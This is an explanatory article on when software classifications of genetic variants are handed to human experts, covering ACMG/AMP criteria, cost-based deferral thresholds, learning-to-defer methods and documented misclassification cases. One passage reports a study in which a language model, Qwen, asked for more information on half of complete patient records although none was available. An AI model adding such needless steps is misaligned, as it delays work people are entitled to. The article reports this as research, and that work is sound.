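# When should an automated classification of a genetic variant be handed to a human expert?

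## What does a laboratory decide when it classifies a variant, and where does software come in?

Clinical genetic testing searches a person's DNA for changes that explain or predict a disease. A variant is any place where that DNA differs from the reference sequence, the standard human genome that laboratories compare samples against. Each person carries about five million variants, nearly all of them harmless. When a patient has one in a gene linked to a disease, somebody has to judge whether it causes the disease. Geneticists call this judgement variant classification, and doctors act on it when they choose treatments, start or stop surveillance, and test relatives for the same variant. Software now performs many of the steps in classification and can propose the classification itself, so laboratories have to decide when to accept the proposal and when to hand the variant to a trained person.

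Missense variants are hard to classify. A missense variant replaces one of the amino acids that make up a protein with another. Proteins tolerate many such replacements but fail because of others, and the DNA sequence alone seldom shows which. We can follow one variant from the sequencing machine to the signed report in an invented case. A four-year-old girl has seizures, delayed development and an unusual facial appearance. Her parents are healthy. She has a missense variant in one copy of a gene firmly linked to this kind of disorder. The variant puts the amino acid cysteine where most people have arginine.

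### From five million variants to a short list

Nobody could examine every variant in the girl's genome, so the laboratory first runs a filter, software that removes variants by fixed criteria. *Best practices for the interpretation and reporting of clinical whole genome sequencing* (Austin-Tse, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group of large laboratories in the United States and Canada do this. Their filters remove variants that are too common in the general population to cause a rare disease, and often those outside genes with a reported link to human disease. The average number of variants left per case ranged from 66 to 314 across the laboratories. A ranker then orders the remaining variants, for instance by how well each gene matches the patient's symptoms. Staff spent an average of 7.3 hours analyzing each case.

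Filtering out a variant has the same effect on the patient as calling it benign, except that no one sees the decision. Some disease-causing variants are more common than the usual frequency cut-offs allow, so many laboratories keep a list of exceptions. Gene lists can also miss a relevant gene because of a difference in wording. Austin-Tse and colleagues warn that a search for "deafness" may return nothing from a database that files the gene *GJB2* under "hearing loss".

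Software that ranks variants carries less risk, as long as staff still review the whole list. Austin-Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing all of it even after finding a likely explanation early, because one patient can have two genetic diseases. In laboratories that follow this advice, ranking helps staff reach the first finding sooner but doesn't save time overall.

### Weighing the evidence

The girl's variant passes the filter, and an analyst starts to collect evidence on it. The usual framework is the ACMG/AMP guideline, named after two American professional bodies, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) sets out 28 criteria, gives each a weight, and provides rules for combining them to assign a variant to one of five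 classes. In a survey cited in *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, 62 of 65 laboratories reported using the five classes.

| Class | What the laboratory asserts | What the clinician may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | The variant causes the named disease | Use it in decisions, with other clinical information where possible |
| Likely pathogenic | It very probably does | Use it together with other evidence of the disease, and keep testing |
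| Uncertain significance (VUS) | The evidence settles neither way | Base no decision on it; try to resolve it; perhaps monitor the patient |
| Likely benign | It very probably does not | Rule it out as the cause when other information agrees |
| Benign | It does not | Rule it out as the cause |

"Likely" here means more than 90% certain, a figure that Richards and colleagues themselves called arbitrary.

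A revision, version 4.0, was expected in 2024, according to ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a development note for a variant interpretation program. ACMG (2025) said that the revision would keep the five classes and add a points system. In March 2026, *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) still described the standards as work in progress. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), an American programme that develops classification standards, labels its calculator for the draft as not intended for clinical use.

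For the girl's variant, the analyst begins with population frequency. The public database gnomAD holds sequence data from some 807,000 people. A variant that occurs there more often than the disease could explain is probably harmless. Hers does not occur there at all, but this is only weak evidence that it causes disease, because many harmless variants occur in only one person or family. Richards and colleagues gave absence a moderate weight. Laner, in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, a set of lecture slides, criticises classifications that have not lowered that weight to supporting, the weakest grade.

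The laboratory next consults variant effect predictors, which score how likely a change is to damage a gene or its protein, often from how little that position has changed across species. Richards and colleagues reported that most missense predictors of their day were 65–80% accurate on known disease variants and tended to call too many changes damaging. Those tools are now old, but old and new predictors alike share much of their input, so agreement among five of them is not five independent pieces of evidence. The 2015 rules count the predictors once, as supporting evidence, and only if they all agree. The guideline also advises against classifying a variant on prediction alone. In the girl's case, the predictors agree that the change is damaging.

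A laboratory assay tests the altered gene or protein directly, for example by measuring whether an enzyme still works. A result from a well-established assay is strong evidence for or against the variant causing disease, and a test on the patient's own tissue is better evidence than one on protein made in a dish. Nobody has run an assay on this variant.

Earlier cases are the fourth kind of evidence. The analyst looks for them in the literature and in ClinVar, a public database where laboratories submit their classifications. The girl's variant is in neither, but other patients with her disorder had a different amino acid change at the same position. That variant has a well-supported pathogenic classification, which counts as moderate evidence that hers is pathogenic too. It is normal for an analyst or a model to find no exact match. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain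 significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of the more than four million variants in ClinVar were each submitted by only one laboratory, which suggests that most have turned up in just one person.

So far the analyst has two moderate criteria and one supporting criterion, which make the variant a VUS under the 2015 rules. The analyst still lacks family data, so the laboratory asks for samples from both of the child's parents. It finds the variant in neither, and confirms by identity testing that they are her biological parents. A new variant in an affected child of unaffected parents is strong evidence of pathogenicity, provided that the child's features fit the gene's disorder reasonably well. One strong and two moderate criteria make the variant likely pathogenic.

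*ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* (Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) recommends a points system to British laboratories, and the same calculation can be done with it. Supporting evidence earns one point, moderate two and strong four. The girl's variant goes from five points, the top of the VUS range, to nine, the top of the likely pathogenic range. With Laner's lower weight for absence, it goes from four to eight, which is still a move from VUS to likely pathogenic.

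A laboratory classifies a variant for a named disease, and the class should not change from one patient to the next. The laboratory has to name the disease because different changes at the same position can have very different effects. In the gene *FGFR3*, replacing one particular lysine with asparagine causes a mild form of short stature, while replacing it with glutamic acid causes a lethal skeletal disorder. Whether a variant explains a particular patient's illness is a separate judgement, which a useful report also needs. Laner calls this clinical interpretation, and the 2015 criteria do not cover it.

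### Software that applies the rules, and software that reads

A rule engine computes a variant's class from the criteria that apply to it. ELLA contains one, and *Variant Selection and Interpretation* describes another, a diagnostic laboratory's modified version of the classifier in the program VarSome. An engine is probably more accurate than a tired analyst at adding up the evidence. Laner's examples of misapplied criteria include a variant classified as "likely pathogenic" even though its evidence adds up to only two points, well inside the VUS range.

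The arithmetic is easy, but somebody must first decide whether an assay reflects what the protein does in the body, or whether four published patients are really two whom overlapping teams reported twice. Richards and colleagues also let laboratories raise or lower the weight of some criteria by professional judgement. An engine's output looks the same whether or not those decisions were sound. Laner lists VarSome and two similar programs among the sources whose classifications a laboratory should never adopt uncritically.

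Language models, programs trained on large bodies of text, have different uses. They can search papers for patients with a given variant, extract assay results, and turn a doctor's notes into a list of symptoms. Austin-Tse and colleagues reviewed earlier text-processing software that produced such symptom lists. In preliminary studies, its lists were more useful for diagnosis than lists people had compiled, but they were longer, and some entries were wrong or unrelated to the reason for the test. A wrong symptom can push the wrong gene up the ranking, and a misread case report can lead the rule engine to count a criterion as met when it isn't.

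Austin-Tse and colleagues concluded in 2022 that automated analysis as a whole was not sensitive or specific enough to replace a human analyst. They wanted a person to check its results before anyone considered reporting them.

### Who the expert is, and what the expert can find

The first expert to see the girl's variant is a variant scientist, typically someone with a doctorate or a genetic counsellor trained in genomics. Austin-Tse and colleagues recommend that a second trained person agree to each decision. A laboratory director then takes responsibility for the result. In the United States, Richards and colleagues call for a board-certified clinical molecular geneticist, a molecular genetic pathologist or an equivalent. The signed report gives the class and the evidence behind it. It should leave out individual predictor scores because doctors who do not know the tools' limits could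 easily misread them. The girl's doctor can now use the result in her care because her symptoms also fit the disorder.

Disease-specific expert panels classify variants without reference to any one patient. ClinGen's panels adapt the general criteria to particular genes and publish their classifications through ClinVar. *The ClinGen Severe Combined Immunodeficiency Disease Variant Curation Expert Panel* (Jacovas, Zelnick and colleagues, 2026) describes this work for seven genes in which variants cause a severe failure of the immune system. Specialists disagree about how far a laboratory may rely on such panels. Laner exempts their classifications from the rule against adopting others' conclusions uncritically. Durkie and colleagues want British laboratories to classify independently of anything already published, including ClinGen's conclusions, but endorse the panels' gene-specific rules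 where these suit local practice.

A human expert differs from the model mostly in being able to seek new evidence. In the girl's case that meant getting two more samples. An analyst can also ask for an RNA test, request unpublished cases from another laboratory, or write to the referring doctor. Richards and colleagues give the example of a patient with hearing loss and an uncertain variant in *SLC26A4*, the gene behind Pendred syndrome. A CT scan of the temporal bone may reveal an abnormality that nobody had had reason to look for. For such cases, Durkie and colleagues describe a meeting between laboratory and clinic, often just an exchange of emails, about whether the patient's features fit the variant.

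Software could weigh most of this evidence once someone had collected it. An expert who only rereads the file the model has already processed has much less to add.

### Abstention, deferral and the uncertain report

A model abstains when it withholds a classification. This adds no information about the variant and gives the patient no result. The abstention becomes a deferral if the laboratory passes the variant to a human expert who decides. Without such a procedure, the variant waits or drops out of the analysis. A variant of uncertain significance (VUS), by contrast, is a finished classification that a director signs and a doctor may have to explain to a family.

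Rule engines blur the difference, because the 2015 rules classify a variant as a VUS by default whenever the criteria are unmet or contradictory. If an engine had processed the girl's variant before her parents gave samples, it would have returned VUS with no indication that their samples could change the result. That VUS would have been an automated classification like any other, even though it looks cautious. Had the laboratory released it, the family would have received an uncertain result when the parents' samples could have led to a likely pathogenic one.

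Deferral does not guarantee a better answer either. If the parents had been unavailable, the analyst might have ended at the same VUS as the engine, and the label alone would not show whether anyone had searched for more evidence. Mighton and colleagues encourage laboratories to state which follow-up tests could change the class, and to divide the VUS class into low, middle and high bands so that doctors know where further work might be useful. Roughly a third of reports from multigene panels, tests that cover many genes at once, include a VUS. When laboratories later reclassify a VUS, they move it towards benign in 75–95% of cases.

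Some VUS classifications never reach the patient. Mighton and colleagues recommend reporting a VUS when it relates to the symptoms that prompted the test. They generally advise against reporting one to people without symptoms, except when there is a suggestive family history or in a few special settings. A healthy adult in a screening programme would therefore usually not be told about a VUS, which is the same outcome for them as if a filter had removed the variant at the start.

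## When does expert review cost less than accepting the automated call?

Every expert review takes staff time. Wrong automated calls are rare by comparison, but they can seriously harm patients. A laboratory that estimates the cost of a review and of a wrong call can use simple algebra to work out which variants are worth an expert's time.

Let p be the probability that a variant is pathogenic, given all the evidence the software has. Let F be the cost of a false pathogenic call, M the cost of a false benign call, and r the cost of one expert review. F and M include all the consequences of the error, such as an unnecessary operation or failure to treat a treatable disease. Both are measured relative to the correct call, which has a cost of zero.

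### With an expert who is never wrong

If the software calls the variant pathogenic, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost of the call is (1 − p)F. If it calls the variant benign, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is pM. Passing the variant to an expert who always finds the right answer costs r, whatever p is.

Review costs less than a benign call when r < pM, which means p > r/M. It costs less than a pathogenic call when r < (1 − p)F, which means p < 1 − r/F. Review therefore costs less than either call when p is between r/M and 1 − r/F.

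Suppose, using invented figures, that a review costs $150, a false pathogenic call costs $30,000 and a false benign call costs $60,000. The lower limit is then 150/60,000 = 0.0025 and the upper limit is 1 − 150/30,000 = 0.995, so an expert should see every variant to which the software assigns a probability of pathogenicity between those limits. That range includes many variants that already qualify for a report class. At 0.90, where "likely pathogenic" begins, accepting the automated call has an expected cost of 0.10 × 30,000 = $3,000, twenty times the price of a review. At 0.99, the usual level for "pathogenic", the expected cost is still $300.

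The range is wide because the two errors cost 200 and 400 times as much as a review. Without an expert, the laboratory would switch from benign to pathogenic calls at p = F/(F + M), where the two calls have equal expected costs. In this example, that is p = 1/3, and either call has an expected cost of $20,000, which is the most a review can save. If a review cost more than that, it would not be worthwhile at any value of p.

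The same arithmetic explains why nobody reviews all five million variants. Suppose one of the variants in the four-year-old girl's genome causes her illness and nothing else is known about any of them. Each has a one in five million chance of being the cause, so ignoring it costs about one cent on average. A filter makes economic sense as long as each variant it removes really has a probability below 0.0025 of being the cause.

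Computer scientists call this reasoning the reject option, and it began with machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and derived the system with the lowest expected risk. The later form of the rule comes from his 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes and a single error cost. If rejecting a case costs a fraction c of what an error costs, the machine should reject whenever p lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it decides only when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8. In genetics, the two errors need separate costs, which is why the range in the example, 0.0025 to 0.995, is asymmetric.

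Doctors arrived at much the same rule for diagnostic tests. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) advises withholding treatment when the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treating without further tests when it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and testing only in between. Their thresholds account for wrong test results, and a laboratory likewise has to account for its experts' mistakes.

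### With an expert who makes mistakes

Suppose that reviewers call 2% of benign variants pathogenic and 1% of pathogenic variants benign. These rates are invented too. A review now costs its price plus the expected damage from the reviewer's own errors:

150 + (1 − p) × 0.02 × 30,000 + p × 0.01 × 60,000 = 150 + 600(1 − p) + 600p = 750

I chose the rates so that both kinds of error contribute $600 and p cancels. The review range now runs from 750/60,000 = 0.0125 to 1 − 750/30,000 = 0.975.

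| Probability of pathogenicity | Expected cost of a benign call | Expected cost of a pathogenic call | Cheapest choice, faultless expert ($150) | Cheapest choice, erring expert ($750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $60 | $29,970 | Benign call | Benign call |
| 0.01 | $600 | $29,700 | Review | Benign call |
| 0.10 | $6,000 | $27,000 | Review | Review |
| 0.50 | $30,000 | $15,000 | Review | Review |
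| 0.90 | $54,000 | $3,000 | Review | Review |
| 0.98 | $58,800 | $600 | Review | Pathogenic call |
| 0.999 | $59,940 | $30 | Pathogenic call | Pathogenic call |

Four fifths of the cost of a review now comes from the expert's mistakes. Halving the price of the expert's time would save $75 per variant, while halving both error rates would save $300.

For other error rates, let a be the share of benign variants that the expert calls pathogenic and b the share of pathogenic variants that the expert calls benign. Setting the cost of review equal to the cost of each automated call gives the two limits:

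- lower limit = (r + aF) / (aF + (1 − b)M)
- upper limit = 1 − (r + bM) / ((1 − a)F + bM)

When r is zero, these formulas are the same as those *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives for an imperfect tuberculosis test. In the example, even if review were free, it would make sense only for probabilities between 0.01 and 0.98.

Expert review can increase a laboratory's losses even when the review is free. Among 1,000 variants with p = 0.005, five are pathogenic, and the expert recognises nearly all five. The expert also calls about 20 of the 995 harmless variants pathogenic, so only one in five of the pathogenic verdicts is right. A pathogenic call costs less than a benign one only when the chance that it is right exceeds one third. A laboratory that acted on these verdicts would therefore lose about $600,000 through errors,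 compared with $300,000 if it had called all 1,000 variants benign. Real reviewers would probably be more suspicious of a pathogenic result for a variant with so little evidence behind it, so assuming fixed error rates exaggerates the problem to some extent.

The range also depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. De Rooij and colleagues report thresholds for patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, which another team had derived from clinicians' decisions about hypothetical cases. For a stable outpatient with possible lung disease, a common rapid test was worth doing when the probability of disease was between 6.2% and 96%. For an unstable inpatient, who might die without treatment, the range was 0.08% to 23%, and above 23% the clinician should treat without testing. Both limits are lower when missing the disease would do more harm. A genetics laboratory therefore has no reason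 to use one review range for every gene it tests.

### When the review ends in a VUS

Experts also often return a VUS, which leaves the family without an answer and may lead the doctor to order follow-up for years. Let v be the cost of a VUS compared with the right answer, and u the share of reviews that end in one. If the expert is always right about the remaining variants, a review costs r + uv on average.

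Suppose v is $1,000 and 80% of reviews end in a VUS. A review then costs 150 + 0.8 × 1,000 = $950, and the review range narrows to 0.016–0.968. Review still looks worthwhile for most uncertain variants if the only alternatives are calling them pathogenic or benign.

But the software can issue a VUS too, as rule engines do by default. An automated VUS costs v and takes no staff time. Review beats it only if r + uv < v, which rearranges to:

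1 − u > r/v

The left side is the share of variants that review settles. If a review costs $150 and a VUS costs $1,000, review has to settle more than 15% of variants to be worthwhile. If it settles only 10%, the total expected cost is $1,050 per variant, and the laboratory would do better to accept the automated VUS. Expert errors raise the threshold. At the error rates used above, they add an expected $600 per settled variant, so review has to settle more than 37.5% of variants.

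Using a single value for v is a simplification, because v should rise with p. A VUS call on a pathogenic variant withholds a diagnosis, while one on a harmless variant mostly causes worry and unnecessary appointments. Refining v would be worthwhile for a laboratory that wanted to use the formula, but the share of variants that review can settle matters more, and that share depends largely on what evidence can still be obtained. The girl's case was an excellent candidate for review because both parents were available for testing, even after adding the cost of two more tests to r. The same variant in an adopted child with no known relatives would have had the same p but a much smaller chance of being resolved. A laboratory could estimate that chance from its own records of which kinds of VUS its analysts had resolved and with what evidence.

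### More variants than hours

The rule so far puts no limit on how many variants a laboratory can review. Most laboratories have a fixed number of analysts, who will not be able to review every variant in the review range.

Chow also considered this situation, minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate instead of minimising expected risk. Machine learning researchers now call this problem selective prediction. A model's coverage is the share of cases it classifies itself, and researchers plot its accuracy on those cases as coverage falls. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, compares a model's curve with that of an ideal abstainer, which would reject all of the model's wrong answers before any of the right ones.

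Requiring a classifier to make no errors on the cases it decides can force it to abstain very often. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) surveys an idealised setting in which a learner starts with a finite list of candidate rules, one of them exactly right. With 1,000 candidates, a simple learner that must never err may have to abstain up to 999 times. A modified version that may err once needs at most about 63 abstentions. These numbers do not carry over to genetic variants, because no one can promise that a list of candidate rules for variants contains one that is exactly right. The result still suggests that a laboratory should be wary of demanding zero errors from the calls it automates.

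Accuracy is also a poor target when one error costs twice as much as the other. In the example, ten errors among 1,000 automated calls cost $300,000 if they are all false pathogenic calls and $600,000 if they are all false benign ones. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested an earlier method that limits the share of rejected cases. One of their datasets held measurements of abalone, a shellfish, with 335 positive and 3,842 negative examples. With a 10% limit on rejections, the method's sensitivity was 46% when both errors cost the same and 78% when a missed positive cost twice as much as a false alarm, as in the example here.

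A laboratory short of time can rank variants by the loss that review avoids per minute. The loss avoided on a variant is the expected cost of the better automated call minus the expected cost of the expert's mistakes. Salaries don't affect the ranking, since the laboratory pays them whichever variants the analysts review. In the four invented examples below, the expected cost of the expert's mistakes is $600, as before.

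| Variant | Probability of pathogenicity | Expected cost of the better automated call | Loss avoided by review | Minutes needed | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | $15,000 | $14,400 | 120 | $120 |
| B | 0.20 | $12,000 | $11,400 | 30 | $380 |
| C | 0.80 | $6,000 | $5,400 | 30 | $180 |
| D | 0.05 | $3,000 | $2,400 | 10 | $240 |

An analyst who starts with the most uncertain variant spends two hours on A and avoids a loss of $14,400. If the analyst instead ranked the variants by loss avoided per minute of review, they would review B, D and C in 70 minutes and avoid a loss of $19,200.

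Ranking variants by uncertainty ignores how long each review takes. It also ranks B and C equally because each is 30 percentage points from even odds, even though the software would call B benign and C pathogenic, and a wrong benign call costs twice as much as a wrong pathogenic one. Even if every review took the same time, ranking by expected loss would give a different order, because expected loss peaks when the probability that a variant is pathogenic is one third, while uncertainty peaks at one half. An analyst who had time only for variants with an expected loss of at least $6,000 would review those with probabilities between 0.10 and 0.80.

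Some evidence from eye medicine suggests that aiming deferral at the more harmful errors helps. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) trained a model to grade diabetic eye disease on a pool of about 40,000 retinal photographs and compared ten scores for choosing which images to defer. When the model deferred the 20% of images with the lowest top probability, which is Chow's rule with equal costs, it called 43.9% of the serious cases among the remaining images safe. Deferring by a more refined measure of overall uncertainty lowered this to 33.9%, and deferring by uncertainty about the serious grades lowered it to 30.2%.

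That is still a lot of missed disease. The ranking also changed when Toure and Stephens estimated the model's uncertainty by a different method: the score that had ranked first barely beat the overall measure, and another of their scores came first. A laboratory would have to test any such score on its own model before using it to set the order of work.

### Models that learn where the expert is better

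The calculations above use one pair of error rates for the expert, but experts are better at some variants than at others. Suppose the software gives a variant a probability of 0.98, so that a pathogenic call has an expected cost of $600. Review by the average expert costs $750, so it isn't worth it. If the variant is in a gene where the expert makes half as many mistakes, review costs $150 + $300 = $450 and is worth it. In a gene where the expert makes twice as many mistakes, review costs $1,350 and isn't worth it even at a probability of 0.96.

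Learning-to-defer methods estimate such differences from data. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) introduced the approach by including the human expert's decisions in the loss that the system minimises. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides which cases go to the expert. Training requires the evidence, the right answer and the expert's verdict for each past case. The system can output "defer" as well as the ordinary classes. An output of "benign" is penalised when the variant was pathogenic, and an output of "defer" is penalised when the expert got that case wrong. Over many cases, the system learns to defer where the expert does better than it does.

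A computer can't easily minimise a count of mistakes, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth function that generalises the usual training objective for classifiers. They prove that this function is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the best deferral rule given enough data and a flexible enough model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) recounts how later work extended the approach to several experts. Other work extended it to a population of experts, which would suit a laboratory whose staff changes. A 2025 method, listed in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), addresses missing expert verdicts and how much work each expert receives.

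For most genetic variants, the best available "right answer" in the training data is an expert's classification, often from a single laboratory. If a system is trained to treat this classification as the truth, the expert who made it will always be scored as correct, and the system will refer far too many variants for review. To avoid this, a laboratory would need variants whose status became clear from evidence the reviewer did not have, such as a later assay or family study. I suspect that few laboratories have enough of these variants to train on.

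Language models raise a similar problem, because they can choose to defer without being trained to do so. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three recent models 50 synthetic patient records, each at four stages of completeness. For each of the 200 resulting versions, a model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information, or pass the case to a clinician. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of them. One model, Qwen, asked for more information on half of the complete records, although no more was available.

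Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's choices with those it made when it could only decide or abstain. With only those two options, it made 32 wrong diagnoses and 105 correct ones. With more options, 14 of the wrong diagnoses became correct diagnoses or deferrals, but it no longer made 43 of the correct ones, and its overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed. Its diagnoses were not clearly more accurate when it chose its own question than when it received a random item from the record.

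This was a small test on artificial patients. It had no correct answer for when a model should defer, and could hardly have had one. How much evidence is sufficient depends on how serious a mistake would be, and the instructions told the models to decide when the evidence was "sufficient" without giving them that information. For the same reason, a laboratory would be unwise to let a language model decide for itself when to defer. It could instead ask the model for a probability and send the variant to an expert if that probability falls within the review range.

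### What the rule takes for granted

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that 98% of the variants scored 0.98 are pathogenic. If only 90% are, the automated call costs $3,000 on average, not the $600 that the score implies. The laboratory would then accept the call even though a $750 review would save it $2,250 on average. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) argues more generally that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class as a partial remedy.

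The scores do not have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold a case falls on. In the example, a variant goes to review whether its true probability is 0.3 or 0.6. But accuracy does matter near the thresholds, 0.0125 and 0.975, where calibration is hardest to check. Among 100 variants scored 0.975, one expects two or three to be harmless, and it takes several hundred variants to tell that rate from twice that rate.

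Rabanser argues that calibration is also not enough, because it does not guarantee that a model ranks its doubtful cases correctly. If 10% of a set of variants are pathogenic, a model that gives every variant a probability of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, but it would send them all to review.

F, M and r also have to be on the same scale. Only their ratios matter, so the scale could be money, years of healthy life or anything else that covers all three. The laboratory pays for the review but the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong call, so a laboratory that counted only its own expenses would review far too little. People also disagree about how bad each error is. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study of Rwandan health workers in which the calculated threshold for treating tuberculosis was 2.8% when it left out cost and regret, and 11.9% when it included them. The same health workers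 put the threshold at 52.5% when asked directly. Any disagreement of this size would also affect the range of cases sent for review.

The last assumption is that the expert's mistakes are independent of the model's, so that the expert misjudges 2% of harmless variants whether or not the model misclassified them too. If the model calls 1,000 variants pathogenic at p = 0.96, forty of them are harmless, and accepting the calls costs $1,200 per variant. An independent expert repeats the mistake on fewer than one of the forty, and review costs $750 per variant, as before. But if the expert is persuaded by the same predictor scores the model used, and repeats the mistake on 20 of the 40, review costs $1,326 per variant, which is $126 more than accepting the automated calls.

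## What does a wrong call cost the patient and the family?

The cost rule in the last section used invented values of $30,000 for F, the cost of a false pathogenic call, and $60,000 for M, the cost of a false benign one. Nobody seems to have published the actual cost of a misclassified variant for any condition, either in money or in quality-adjusted life-years, which count years of life weighted by the person's health. Researchers and journalists have documented a few families' cases, some disease rates with and without treatment, and how often laboratories revise a variant's class. This evidence is enough to work out what F and M must include and, for a few kinds of test, roughly how they compare.

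### Pathogenic calls that turned out to be doubtful or wrong

In July 2015, a woman in an American family was told that she had a harmful variant in *BRCA2*. Such variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Thirteen people in the family took the test, eleven had the variant, and seven had their ovaries and fallopian tubes removed. Two sisters also had both breasts removed. In 2019 Myriad Genetics, which had run almost all of the tests, reclassified the variant from pathogenic to uncertain significance (VUS).

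Marcus (2019), in *A Genetic Test Led Seven Women in One Family to Have Major Surgery*, follows one of the sisters, Katy Mathes, a teacher in Colorado. Her test report put her risk of breast cancer by age 70 at up to 84%, compared with 7.3% in the general population, and her risk of ovarian cancer at up to 27%, compared with 0.7%. She had one child and gave up having another. After the mastectomy, an incision would not stay closed, and she couldn't pick up her son for more than nine months. She needed three more operations and takes hormones for early menopause. CBS News reports in *After Cancer-Prevention Surgeries, Women Learn BRCA Gene Test May Have Been Wrong* that she also worried her insurer would refuse to pay for further surgery because she no longer had the classification that led to the first.

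The original pathogenic call may have been correct. When Myriad reclassified the variant, six other laboratories still listed it as likely pathogenic in a public database. The original classification relied heavily on a 2011 experiment which indicated that the variant alters the *BRCA2* protein, and one of the scientists behind the experiment told Marcus that he stood by the conclusion. Myriad had seen the variant in only 38 people, 12 of them from this family. Mathes told CBS News that her risk had gone from 84% to nothing, but her genetic counsellor's new estimate was 21%, which is still above average. Myriad gave the 84% figure to anyone with a positive *BRCA* result, whatever the variant.

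Doctors at the Mayo Clinic documented a clearer error. After a 13-year-old boy died suddenly, doctors tested his brother in his place and found a variant in *KCNQ1*, one of the genes behind long QT syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder that can kill without warning. Grens reports in *Genotyping "Surrogates" Misdiagnoses Deadly Heart Condition* that tests then found the same variant in other relatives. More than 20 family members received the diagnosis, and the brother received an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm.

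None of the relatives who came to Mayo for a second opinion had symptoms, and their heart traces were normal at rest and on a treadmill. By then the dead boy's brother had been shocked twice by his defibrillator for no reason. The researchers then analysed the dead boy's own DNA and found a different defect, which had caused a heart muscle disease and which no one else in the family had. According to Mayo Clinic's *Sudden cardiac death of teen reminds physicians of promises, challenges of precision medicine*, 40% of the patients who arrived there with a diagnosis of long QT syndrome left without it. People who seek a second opinion probably have weaker diagnoses than most, so the share among everyone with the diagnosis should be lower.

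The third example concerns hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle best known as a cause of sudden death in young athletes. In *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016) searched the records of a leading laboratory in Boston and found seven patients whom it had told, between 2005 and 2007, that a harmless variant was pathogenic or presumed pathogenic. Five were of African ancestry, though Black patients made up only 8% of the people the laboratory tested. It had no ancestry on record for the other two.

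Two variants accounted for all seven reports. The studies that first linked them to the disease had compared patients with 85 and 100 healthy people, and neither study had explicitly recruited people of African ancestry, in whom both variants are fairly common. Manrai and colleagues calculated that a comparison group of 200 people that included 20 Black Americans would have had a 50% chance of exposing the misclassification of the rarer variant.

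All seven patients already had signs of heart disease, so the error may have mattered less to them than to their relatives. Two of them, aged 59 and 75, had features or symptoms of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy but no recorded diagnosis. Manrai and colleagues warn that when the diagnosis is in doubt, a false result can make a defibrillator look more useful than it is. Nobody knows what was done to these seven patients. The records don't show whether the laboratory contacted their families after it reclassified the variants as benign.

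### How testing relatives multiplies an error

When a laboratory reports a pathogenic variant, doctors usually offer the patient's relatives a test for that variant, a practice called cascade testing. If the condition is dominant, meaning that one altered copy of the gene can cause it, each parent, sibling and child typically has a one in two chance of sharing the variant. *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* (Slavin, Manjarrez and colleagues, 2019) covers 25 patients whose variants were moved from a class that doctors act on to one that they don't, or the reverse. Those patients had 150 living adult parents, siblings and children. If half of these relatives carried the variant, each misclassification applied to an average of three of them as well as the patient, not counting aunts, cousins and other more distant relatives.

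Repeating the test does not expose a wrong classification, although a second sample would probably reveal that a laboratory had mixed up two blood samples. A relative's test only establishes whether the variant is present, and the laboratory then gives it the same class. Eleven positive results in the *BRCA2* family looked like a great deal of evidence, but they all depended on one judgement. The relatives' health would have been better evidence. In the long QT family, the relatives' normal heart traces made the Mayo doctors suspicious.

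Counting relatives raises M as well as F, because a missed pathogenic variant leaves them unprotected too. Suppose four people bear the cost of each error, so that F is $120,000 and M is $240,000. With an expert who is never wrong, the review range widens from 0.0025–0.995 to about 0.0006–0.9988. With the expert who makes mistakes, it widens only from 0.0125–0.975 to about 0.011–0.979, because the same relatives also bear the cost of the expert's errors. So for genes where relatives are routinely tested, a laboratory gains much more by making its reviewers more accurate than by sending them a slightly wider range of variants.

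A false pathogenic call can also harm relatives who don't have the variant because, as Manrai and colleagues point out, doctors tell them they need no further surveillance. Suppose the patient's heart disease is actually caused by a dominant variant in another gene, inherited from a parent. A sister who tests negative for the harmless variant still has a one in two chance of carrying the disease-causing one, but her doctor no longer monitors her, just as if that variant had been wrongly called benign.

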